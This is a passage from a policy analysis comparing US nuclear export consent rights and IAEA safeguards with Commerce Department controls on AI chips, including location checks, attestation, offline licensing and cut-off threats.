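An approval that lasted for one generation of chips, perhaps four or five years, would give an operator most of the certainty it needs. The operator could sign up a customer for the working life of the machines without fearing a refusal halfway through. The exporting state could review the operator again when it ordered replacements. The duty to ask about new uses should last longer than the approval, because old accelerators often go to another owner, and enough of them together can still train models.

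The building is harder to fit into this schedule because a data center and its power supply may take twenty years to pay for, and investors need some assurance that the operator will be able to buy the next three or four generations of chips. A long agreement could provide that assurance by fixing the conditions for future approvals, such as which customers to exclude and what records to keep, while leaving the amount of computing power to be set again with each generation.

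## Who checks how the material or the chips are used

Conditions on an approval have little effect if nobody can find out whether the holder follows them. In nuclear trade, the host state keeps records of the material and international inspectors check them. The origin state has little information of its own and relies on both. No international inspectors check how data centers use chips, so the United States has made the companies that sell and operate the chips do most of the checking.

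### What IAEA inspectors look for

A country without nuclear weapons that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The model text that Kerr and Nikitin quote gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all of this material.

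The host state first accounts for its own nuclear material. Each plant records what it receives, ships, produces and uses, and a national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA. The plant also measures its whole stock about once a year. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the reports, count fuel assemblies, take radiation readings and collect samples. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

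Counting works well at a power station, where the fuel comes in separate assemblies. At a reprocessing plant, the plutonium moves through pipes and tanks in solution, and measurement errors matter much more. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one bomb. Inspectors therefore also take measurements during the year and monitor how the plant is operating.

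Comprehensive agreements did little to help inspectors find material that a country had not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared material passed inspection. In response, the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that accepts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.

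The United States does not learn from IAEA inspections what is happening to its own material. The inspectors do not record which governments have rights over the uranium or plutonium they measure, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The IAEA also treats a country's inventory as confidential and does not share it with other member states unless the parties agree.

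IAEA inspectors do not enforce US consent rights. If a country reprocesses US-obligated fuel at a declared plant without asking the United States, the IAEA's accounts still balance. The breach would show up only in the separate obligation accounts, and only if the United States compared its accounts with the partner country's.

### What the United States could not find

GAO examined whether US agencies could make that comparison. Its auditors read all 27 cooperation agreements then in force, reviewed export data and visit records, interviewed officials, and visited four countries that held US-obligated material. They did not choose these countries at random, so their observations there may not apply to other partners, but their findings about the agreements cover every partner.

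The auditors asked the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a current list of the material by country, facility and amount, but neither agency supplied one. The government's main database recorded exports accurately, but officials had not collected the data to show what happened afterwards, such as whether a reactor had used up the fuel or a plant had reprocessed it. A long-serving contractor had tried to combine lists from several offices but could not reconcile them.

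The United States had the right to ask for much of this information. Every agreement provided for inventory reports on request, except the one with China and three from before 1978. But the United States exchanged annual totals with only five partners, and details of individual facilities with only one. The report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which then had 27 member states, was a single page.

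In 1992 Congress gave U.S. agencies 90 days to report where exported highly enriched uranium was and how its holders had used it. The agencies verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or less than 7 percent. American figures matched the partner's in 22 cases and differed in six, and in the other eight the partner did not reply in time. GAO found no later attempt to finish the count.

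The other 16,340 kilograms were not necessarily missing. The 22 matching cases were probably small holdings, since an average of 53 kilograms each would account for everything the agencies verified. A few large holders could explain most of the gap. The agencies said in 1993 that a thorough comparison would depend on Euratom's cooperation. By 2011, officials believed that more than 10,000 kilograms were in special reactor fuels in Germany, France and Japan. GAO describes the 17,500 kilograms as the amount exported in one place and the amount still abroad in another, so the percentage is only approximate.

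The audit's findings about storage matter more for consent rights. Officials told GAO that they had no list of the approved storage facilities for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, apart from those named in one partner's agreement. GAO concluded that nobody knew whether the United States was fully exercising its rights to approve storage, reprocessing and retransfer.

The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all rejected the recommendation to track the material comprehensively. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that they called it unwarranted and impractical. They pointed to IAEA safeguards, which are a reasonable answer to worries about a secret bomb programme. But safeguards do not help with consent, because the United States needs to know whose obligations apply to which material in order to exercise its consent rights.

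The agencies had a better argument about reciprocity: cooperation agreements generally bind both sides, so a partner could demand the same details from the United States. Australia would have to report on a few facilities holding American material, while the United States would have to report on hundreds holding Australian material. GAO accepted that reciprocity needed careful thought, but noted that the agencies had no analysis showing that tracking would be expensive. It also found that major exporters and importers elsewhere, including Australia, compared inventories with all their partners every year.

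In a later report, GAO found that the agencies had still not completed an inventory of US plutonium abroad and still considered doing so impractical.

### Visits by invitation, and safeguards in reserve

American officials sometimes inspect foreign facilities to check how well they are guarded, rather than how the material is used. The Energy Department leads these physical-protection visits, which began in 1974. No cooperation agreement in force in 2011 gave the United States a specific right to verify security on site, so the teams needed the partner country's permission, except in India, where a separate arrangement provided for access.

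GAO counted 55 visits by US teams from 1994 to 2010. The sites met international security guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21, and the results of the other seven are unknown. In 13 of the 21 cases, US teams took five years or more to return. GAO also identified 12 facilities that had received large amounts of highly enriched uranium and that no US team had ever visited.

The State Department replied that partners had let its teams into every site they had asked to see. Even if that is true, the reply does not cover sites the teams did not ask to see. At one research reactor, the supervisor objected to the team's findings, saying that security was a matter of national sovereignty. Officials had more influence when a partner wanted something, and in two cases since 2000 they had used a pending export licence to get a visit.

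U.S. agreements also typically include fallback safeguards, under which the two governments would arrange other inspections if the IAEA could no longer carry out its own. Officials told GAO that the United States had never used these provisions, because the IAEA had always been able to do its work. They are therefore untested, and a government that had just expelled the IAEA might not accept American inspectors either. The Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement, by contrast, is supposed to operate from the start.

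### Host-state records without an inspectorate

No treaty requires a host state to keep accounts of its AI chips, but Malaysia may start doing so. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the most common type of accelerator, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The announcement did not by itself give the United States access to the figures.

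Import records would show how many chips a data center should have, and power readings would give a rough idea of how many are running. But power readings would not show whether the tenant is Malaysian or Chinese. Ninety-five eight-chip H100 servers would be enough to exceed the remote access rule's threshold, and they draw about one megawatt at full load, not counting cooling. The National Law Review notes that BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A Chinese tenant could exceed the threshold using about a tenth of a 10-megawatt data center.

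No international agency exists that could find errors in Malaysia's records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes creating one. National regulators would first require risk assessments for the largest training runs, and then usage reports and audits of data centers. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems, and eventually try inspections of its own. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips.

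Belfield explicitly compares AI chips with nuclear technology and thinks chips are easier to control in one respect. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers jointly regulate has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. This concentration helps a regulator count new chips as they leave the factory, but it is less useful for finding out what thousands of customers who rent the chips do with them. Belfield expects the necessary institutions to take years or decades to build.

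Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on hardware guarantees, describe what an international body would have to do to make chips trustworthy enough for rival governments. It would keep a registry of chip factories, advanced chips and large data centers, watch production, and take finished devices apart to look for tampering. They suggest testing about one in a thousand. If someone has tampered with *n* devices, the chance of catching at least one is

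1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

or about 63 percent for 1,000 devices and 99 percent for 5,000. For 100 devices it is under 10 percent. Testing at that rate would probably expose an attempt to equip a large secret cluster, but not an attempt to steal a single model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would check whatever rules its members had agreed on, which might not include American consent rights. To notice that an operator had taken on a Chinese tenant without a licence, its inspectors would need to know which customers BIS had approved, just as IAEA inspectors would need the obligation codes to tell which nuclear material was subject to American consent.

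### BIS's own inspectors

BIS officers carry out end-use checks abroad. They may visit a buyer before the agency grants a licence, to see whether the company is real and the order makes sense, or afterwards, to see whether the goods are where they should be. For chips, an officer can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the shipping papers. That can expose smuggling, but the officer has to see the operator's customer records to learn who is renting the machines.

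BIS has few people for this work. In the mid-2020s it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, with only one, in Singapore, covering most of Southeast Asia. It also sent agents from the United States on shorter trips. Together they carried out more than a thousand checks a year, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment.

Officers also depend on the host government's cooperation. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List after 60 days, which restricts trade with it. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. The policy penalizes the company for its government's refusal. The nuclear agencies had no comparable response when a partner did not invite them.

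Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether more licensing can make up for weak enforcement, and notes that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries. The new country licences and the monthly reports on exempt American-headquartered recipients will at least produce records. The monthly reports could also give BIS the kind of regular information GAO wanted for uranium.

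### The seller has to ask

The remote access rule relies on customer checks for most data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A chip seller therefore has to check the data center's tenants as well as the data center itself.

Under a note to Section 744.24, quoted in the National Law Review, a seller that wants to show it did not know of a restricted use should obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The information should cover whether any tenant is owned or controlled by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS included indirect control so that a Chinese group could not escape the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

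If the data center will not or cannot supply enough information, the seller must treat this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" of a restricted use. The seller may proceed without a licence only if it resolves the doubt first. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that a restricted use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

Suppose the Norwegian operator with 5,000 H100s orders another 1,000, and the seller asks about its tenants. The operator says its contracts forbid it to answer. The law then presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use, even if every tenant is Norwegian. The seller can press for better information, apply for a licence or give up the sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they need. Many operators will therefore have to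 renegotiate with their tenants.

The chip rule presumes misuse when an operator doesn't answer. This is probably the strongest part of the rule, because it gives the operator a reason to provide information without BIS having to send anyone. Nobody made that presumption in the nuclear case when eight partners failed to answer in time about their highly enriched uranium.

But it works through the seller and depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. If the Norwegian operator takes on a Chinese tenant six months after the last delivery, the operator must apply to BIS itself, and no seller has an immediate reason to ask about tenants. The question comes up again with the next order. The nuclear teams had similar leverage when a partner needed an export licence, but a growing data center buys chips far more often than a research reactor needs new fuel.

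Sellers are also inconsistent inspectors, because they want the order and may have little ability to trace a tenant's ownership through several holding companies. A tenant can deceive an honest operator in the same way. Possible penalties give sellers and operators a reason to be careful, but neither is as independent as an IAEA inspector, and BIS sees the results of their checks only if it requests the records or receives an application.

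### Measuring the work itself

For billing, operators already collect a good deal of information about their tenants' work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses how well this and other evidence could support regulation. Its "near-term" rating means that a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Ansari's rating |
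|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Chip types, chip-hours and network connections | Work with other providers or on private machines | Deployable now |
| Power readings | That a large group of chips is busy | Whether the work is AI or, say, climate modelling | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Training that someone has disguised | Deployable now if tenants cooperate |
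| Customer identity checks | Who the tenant and its owners are | A customer that divides its work among providers | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations the chip has performed | Who ordered them and why | Needs research and development |

Automatic classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and memory traffic. But when training jobs are rare, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be other work. Suppose 20 of a data center's 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both training and other work. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so only 28 percent of the flagged jobs would be training. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against tenants who try to deceive them.

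A classifier or metering would help enforce a rule that required consent for large training runs, but neither would do much to help enforce Section 744.24, which depends on who the customer is. An exact count of operations would show that 800 chips had spent a month on a large job, but not that the tenant's parent company was in Shanghai.

### What location checks and attestation can prove

Location verification answers a different question, which is whether a chip is still where it should be. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be:

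maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia or Singapore but not in China. Delaying the answer only makes the chip look farther away, and the owner cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and uses it in another machine, because that machine can then answer from Malaysia while the chip is elsewhere.

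Checking a chip's location helps detect unauthorized reexports, the chip counterpart of nuclear retransfers. It cannot detect remote access, because a chip in Malaysia passes every location test even when a Chinese company is renting it.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software that data center operators could use to monitor their chips, including their location. Because operators could choose whether to install it, the software would be a weaker safeguard than a check they could not switch off.

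Hardware attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own state, which Nvidia's H100 can already produce. The report can show that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, the basic software that controls it. In a suitably designed system, it can also include a digital fingerprint of the program that the chip has loaded. A checker who knows the fingerprint of an approved program can confirm that the tenant is running only that program. The checker cannot use a fingerprint to work out the purpose of a program they have never seen.

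A report of how much training a chip has done would need a reliable meter behind it to count as proof. Existing AI chips count their operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for finding faults and the operator can reach them through the firmware. A more ambitious design adds a separate guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant case, to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Nobody yet knows how much this would slow the chip down.

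Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, then another four years to get them into wide use. Even if development had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, wide use would come between late 2031 and 2034. Most chips now in data centers would be out of service by then.

Ansari also argues that the hardware only has to show when someone has broken into it, not make breaking in impossible. The IAEA takes this approach with its seals, which a thief can cut but cannot easily restore. The comparison holds for chips only if someone visits the data center to inspect them.

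### What tenants would have to reveal

Tenants have good reasons to object to this checking. A competitor can work out from the length and size of a training run when a new model is coming. An operator's customer list is valuable too, and under the remote access rule it may go to a chip supplier that also sells to the operator's rivals. Foreign governments may worry more about American spying. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in one of its chips, citing American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

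Operators may not be able to tell the authorities what their chips are being used for. The H100's confidential-computing mode encrypts a customer's data and model so that the operator cannot read them, and a bank or hospital may insist on this before it rents a chip. The operator can still record how many chips it provided and to whom.

Researchers have proposed ways to check chips without reading what is on them. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor checks whether randomly chosen chips are in use by sending them cryptographic challenges. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run.

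If an operator secretly used 800 of its 5,000 chips while declaring them idle, 20 random challenges would have about a 97 percent chance of reaching at least one of them, so the test can expose this kind of hidden use. But commercial operators try to keep all their chips busy, and the test cannot detect a false customer name, because a chip working for a declared Norwegian customer looks the same as one working for an undeclared Chinese customer.

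For the remote access rule, an operator could in principle use cryptography to prove that it provides a total of less than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from restricted countries, without revealing its customer list. However, the proof would depend on accurate ownership records. If the operator had recorded a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary as independent, the conclusion would be wrong even though the proof was mathematically correct.

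An independent auditor could check those ownership records and tell the seller only whether the operator was below the threshold. The IAEA similarly sees a country's accounts without passing them on. The wording of the BIS note may allow this, since the seller needs information about the customer checks and about whether any tenant has restricted owners, but not necessarily a full list of names. BIS would still have to decide whether an auditor's certificate was "sufficient information".

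Tenants would also have to trust any hardware that reports on them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough for rival states, and recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest open designs that foreign experts can examine. If that is not enough, each of two rival blocs could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two produced different results. This would cost more than using one processor, and both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the results.

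## What backs the right: return, cutting off supply, and the supplier's bargaining power

If the United States learns that a partner has reprocessed fuel without permission, or that a data center abroad is serving a Chinese company without a licence, American officials cannot simply go and collect the fuel or chips from another country. They can demand the goods back, refuse to send more, or withhold something else the holder wants. The value of a consent right depends largely on how much those measures would hurt the holder.

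### The right of return and Section 129

The right of return that Section 123 requires applies only after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards, so it would not by itself let the United States reclaim fuel that a partner had reprocessed without consent. Most agreements since 1978 also let the United States demand return if the partner breaks the conditions on reprocessing, storage or retransfer.

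The 2008 agreement with India gives a still broader right of return. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, either government may demand its exports back for any reason once it has given notice of termination and stopped cooperating. Termination takes effect a year after notice, and the demand must arrive before then. The two governments must also consult and consider whether a changed security environment explains the events that led to the termination. India could cite this provision if it tested a weapon after Pakistan or China did.

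An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment concluded that the agreement allows return in theory but aims to limit the discretion to demand it. The State Department disagreed, telling Congress that the United States could give notice and stop cooperating at once (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008, *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions*). It seems to be right about the law, since the consultations do not bind either side. But a government that takes its goods back must pay their fair market value and the cost of removing them, and spent fuel is highly radioactive and must be shipped in heavy shielded casks.

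It is unclear whether the United States has ever formally used the right of return. India's nuclear tests were the obvious occasions to use it, but the first, in 1974, came before Congress wrote the clause, and by the second, in 1998, the agreement covering American fuel in India had expired. Many countries have returned American nuclear material, usually because both governments wanted it moved.

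Section 129 stops future exports instead of recovering past ones, and it applies to more kinds of misconduct. Kerr and Nikitin list the grounds. The United States must end nuclear exports to a country without recognized nuclear-weapon status if the President determines that, since 10 March 1978, it has:

- detonated a nuclear device;
- ended or materially violated its IAEA safeguards; or
- done work of direct significance for making nuclear explosives and not made enough progress towards stopping.

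The United States must end nuclear exports to any country that has materially violated its cooperation agreement, helped a country without nuclear weapons to get them, or supplied such a country with reprocessing technology outside a US-supported international arrangement. Reprocessing US-obligated fuel without authorization violates the agreement, so it could lead to a cut-off.

The cut-off is mandatory only once the President makes the determination. The President can also waive it on finding that stopping exports would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize security. Congress has 60 days of continuous session to object to a waiver. A partner that the United States needs for other reasons can therefore hope to escape the cut-off, as India did. A 2006 law let the President exempt cooperation with India from the cut-off that its 1998 tests would have required, but not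 from one after any future test.

### Tarapur: the fuel stops, but the claim remains

In 1963 the United States agreed to help India build a 380-megawatt nuclear power station at Tarapur. According to an Atomic Energy Commission letter printed in the U.S. Congress hearings *International Agreements for Cooperation*, India would buy all of the station's enriched uranium from the United States for the life of the agreement, up to 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service calls the deal anomalous because other American agreements reportedly did not guarantee fuel.

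The terms on plutonium were less clear. India planned to build its own reprocessing plant, and the commission said the agreement would permit reprocessing there, subject to safeguards. But the clause required the two governments to first determine jointly that safeguards could be effective. India regarded this as a technical question with only one reasonable answer, while the United States treated its part in the decision as a right to refuse. The United States also had the first option to buy any plutonium India did not need for peaceful purposes, so it could have removed some of the material without alleging a breach.

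The plutonium in India's 1974 explosion came from CIRUS, not Tarapur. Canada had supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and the United States had provided heavy water for it. Congress responded with the 1978 Act, which required countries to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities to receive further exports. India refused the safeguards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license more fuel.

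President Carter approved two more shipments by executive order in 1980. Two Senate committees held hearings on them that June, published as the U.S. Senate's *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980). The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking them. The United States sent no more fuel after those shipments.

Cutting off the fuel weakened the American position on reprocessing. India could argue that the United States had broken its own guarantee and no longer had standing to enforce India's promises. Washington avoided a complete break by letting France supply the fuel under the terms of the American agreement. The change also made India less dependent on foreign factories. The United States had originally sent finished fuel rods, but France sent uranium hexafluoride, which India converted and made into fuel in Hyderabad, according to Business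 India (1993).

In 1983, three years after the last fuel shipment, India still needed American spare parts for its Tarapur nuclear station, which gave the United States some bargaining power. U.S. *Senate Resolution 198* (1983) refers to an "urgent request" from India for reactor components for the station.

Both sides expected that power to end in 1993, when the agreement expired. India said it could then use the plutonium for any purpose, including weapons. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), an advocacy brief, argued that this announcement was itself a breach. It urged the United States to have France suspend deliveries until India gave assurances and, if that failed, to demand that India repay its development loans early. Fuel that arrived in the late 1980s would still be in the reactors or cooling when the agreement ended, and by then the United States would have no deliveries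 left to suspend.

The United States did not follow this advice. In a 1993 news report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, an Indian official said that the expiry would end safeguards at Tarapur and free India to reprocess. An American official replied that reprocessing required US consent, which the United States had not given and was unlikely to give. According to Business India, India had a strong legal case. India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo* later reported that the United States had neither removed the spent fuel nor accepted India's claim.

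Neither government got a ruling on whether the consent right had survived. India agreed to new IAEA safeguards on Tarapur and left the spent fuel in storage. By the 2010 reprocessing arrangement, American-origin spent fuel had been accumulating there for nearly 40 years, according to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010).

India's restraint is the best evidence that the American claim retained some force. But India had another reason to be careful, because it needed a foreign seller of enriched uranium for Tarapur. French supply ended in 1993 or 1995, depending on the account, and China and then Russia took over. A seller would have had more trouble justifying deliveries if India had started making unsafeguarded plutonium from the previous supplier's fuel.

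The dispute also made India's next agreement harder to negotiate. Varadarajan (2009) reported that Indian officials, remembering Tarapur, considered any uncertainty about reprocessing consent a deal breaker. They also wanted a fuel reserve large enough to last their reactors' lifetimes, which would leave India with little reason to fear a cut-off. A spokesperson for India's governing party said in 2008 that such a reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries stopped cooperating after a nuclear test. Congress had already tried to limit the reserve to reasonable operating needs, and the State Department said that American fuel assurances were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a test.

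### Taiwan: pressure without much need for consent rights

Taiwan began working towards a nuclear weapons option after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor similar to CIRUS from Canada, and the Taiwanese reactor started up in 1973. Taiwan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant from Western Europe but dropped the purchase when the United States objected. Its nuclear research institute built a small reprocessing laboratory instead.

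In 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised the United States that Taiwan would not reprocess. American experts inspected the institute, and in 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan end all reprocessing work and temporarily shut down the reactor. Taiwan complied and dismantled the laboratory.

About ten years later, the institute was building new hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. Hot cells have ordinary research uses, but technicians could also have used these to separate plutonium. Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was a CIA informant, and the agency brought him to the United States in January 1988. The United States then demanded that Taiwan stop the work and close the reactor permanently, and Taiwan did both that year.

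Consent rights can explain only a small part of this. The reactor was Canadian, so the United States could not claim its plutonium as it claims plutonium from an American reactor. The American demands also covered reprocessing of material from any source, which went well beyond what a right over particular items would normally support.

Taiwan's electricity supply gave the United States more influence. All six of Taiwan's power reactors were American designs that depended on American cooperation, and by the mid-1980s they produced about half of its electricity. Taiwan also relied on the United States for defence. A mutual defence treaty was in force in 1977, and after it ended in 1980 Taiwan still bought most of its major weapons from the United States. American diplomats warned in the 1970s that reprocessing would endanger both nuclear cooperation and the wider relationship, so it is impossible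 to say exactly how much each threat contributed. Security dependence probably mattered most in the first confrontation, when the power stations were only starting up.

India did not need American protection the way Taiwan did, and it resisted for decades. But even Taiwan resumed suspicious work after making a promise, and the United States learned how far the work had gone only through an informant inside the institute. Taiwan's current cooperation agreement rules out enrichment and reprocessing and, according to Kerr and Nikitin, has no expiry date. Taiwan's last reactor closed in May 2025, so a threat to withhold fuel would now have little effect.

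### What BIS can do to a data center

BIS has no general right to demand that a foreign operator return chips it acquired lawfully. Its simplest remedy is to refuse a licence for the operator's next order. BIS can also put the operator on the Entity List, which usually means that anyone supplying it with American technology needs a licence and is unlikely to get one. The listing affects network equipment and software as well as accelerators. Banks and customers also often avoid listed companies, even when the law doesn't require them to.

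A denial order is more severe, because it bars a company from taking part in transactions involving items under the EAR. In April 2018, BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telephone equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within about a month it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump intervened after speaking to China's president, and BIS lifted the order in July in return for a $1 billion penalty, a $400 million deposit and new management. The case shows that a cut-off can quickly halt a manufacturer that needs a steady flow of parts, and that a president can trade away an export penalty, much as a president can waive a cut-off under Section 129.

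A data center would probably survive a cutoff longer than ZTE did, because its accelerators need electricity and maintenance but not a daily supply of American parts. If the manufacturer stopped software updates, the machines could keep running the installed versions. Over time the operator would miss security fixes and support for new kinds of models, and some software needs a paid subscription. A skilled operator could work around much of this for a year or two.

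The law on past violations could be more disruptive. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may knowingly sell, finance, service or use an item involved in an export violation without BIS's permission. If an operator moved its H100s to a restricted use without a licence, a repair company that knew about it could break the law by fixing them. The operator would still have the chips, but reputable companies would have good reason not to service, finance or resell them.

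The President can also restrict imports from companies that violate national security export controls. This would hurt an electronics group that sells televisions in the United States and runs data centers as a sideline, but it would hardly affect the Norwegian operator in the earlier examples, which exports nothing to the United States and rents its chips to customers in Europe.

### Chips that stop without permission

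Some researchers have proposed building the remedy into the chip, in a scheme known as offline licensing:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a public key for checking signatures.
2. The licensing authority sends the operator a signed file that permits that chip to do a certain amount of work.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts its operations.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the operator loads a new file.

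The operator can carry the file into the building on a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection. At its peak 8-bit speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, an H100 would use an allowance of 5 × 10^21 operations in about 29 days. At 40 percent of that speed, the allowance would last 73 days.

The licensing proposals would give chips a recurring need for the supplier's cooperation, which most reactors already have. A reactor typically needs new fuel every one or two years, so its supplier has regular opportunities to refuse. A chip has no such need unless its designers create one. This parallel is an inference from how the two technologies work, and the proposals do not depend on it.

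The length of the licence determines how useful it is. If BIS issued 90-day licences to the Norwegian operator and discovered a breach at a random time during one of them, the operator would have 45 days left on average. In that time, its 5,000 H100s could complete about three-quarters of a training run of 10^25 operations. Shorter licences would leave less time after a breach was discovered, but honest operators would depend more on prompt renewals.

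The idea became a diplomatic issue in 2025. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, said in May that he was preparing a bill on tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and cited American experts who said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The United States had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the chip in question, the H20, in China.

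Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a vulnerability that hackers and hostile states could exploit. His main historical example was the Clipper chip, a US government design of the 1990s that encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Researchers found security flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional monitoring software that the owner controls, but such software would not help an exporting state stop an uncooperative owner.

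The objection is strongest against a chip that obeys a remote command to stop. Anyone who stole the signing key for that command could disable hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries at once. Under offline licensing, a thief with the key could issue new licences but could not cancel those already in use. The risk there is that the authority might be unable or unwilling to renew licences. If a cyberattack kept the authority from signing licences for longer than the licence period, every chip under the scheme would stop.

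Engineers could reduce these risks by dividing the signing key among several organizations, or by making chips slow down instead of stopping when their permits expire. Foreign buyers would still have a political objection, because a government that relies on licensed chips has to trust the United States not to let the permits expire during a trade dispute.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose kill switches, since customers would prefer chips that nobody else can turn off, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong. Known designs could probably support a small trial in data centers whose owners agreed to it, but there is little evidence yet that such a system would be safe across millions of chips.

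### What makes a threat to cut off supply work

Without such a mechanism, the exporting state has to rely mainly on the operator's need for future supplies. An operator thinking only about money would break the rule if its gain exceeded the expected loss:

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from the breach, *p* is the chance that the exporting state finds out and acts, and *L* is what the operator loses if it does.

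Suppose a Chinese company offers the Norwegian operator one dollar per chip-hour above the market price for 800 H100s, which would earn the operator about $7 million extra over a year. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, the threat of cutting off American supply deters the operator only if losing that supply would cost it more than $28 million. An operator that had spent $150 million on 5,000 chips and planned to replace them would probably lose more than that, but one that intended to close in two years would lose much less. These prices and probabilities are only illustrative.

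The loss is large only if there are few suppliers, rival products are poor substitutes, and the buyer will need more. The United States no longer has this bargaining power in the reactor market. In the mid-2020s, Russia was building about 20 reactors in seven foreign countries, including Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and India. In June 2025, Kazakhstan chose Russia's state company Rosatom to lead construction of its first large nuclear plant and said a Chinese company would lead the second. China had exported power reactors only to Pakistan, where construction of another began at the end of 2024, but its large domestic programme makes it a plausible supplier to other countries.

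Fuel is somewhat harder to replace than a reactor contract. *Multilateral nuclear fuel supply guarantees & spent fuel management* describes the fuel industry as an oligopoly and notes that Western countries had only one supplier of enrichment in the mid-1970s. But it finds no case in which a country with comprehensive safeguards had to shut a nuclear power plant because someone refused it fuel. This does not prove that fuel suppliers lack power, because a threat can influence a buyer without being carried out. In any case, Russia now has about 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. The United States bought so much Russian enriched uranium that when Congress banned its import in 2024, it allowed waivers until the end of 2027.

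American chip suppliers are in a much stronger position. Nvidia, AMD and Google compete with one another, but all three are American companies, so a buyer that BIS has cut off cannot switch from one to another. All three depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. This exposes the United States to its allies' decisions but does not give a sanctioned data center another supplier.

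### Huawei and the missing alternative

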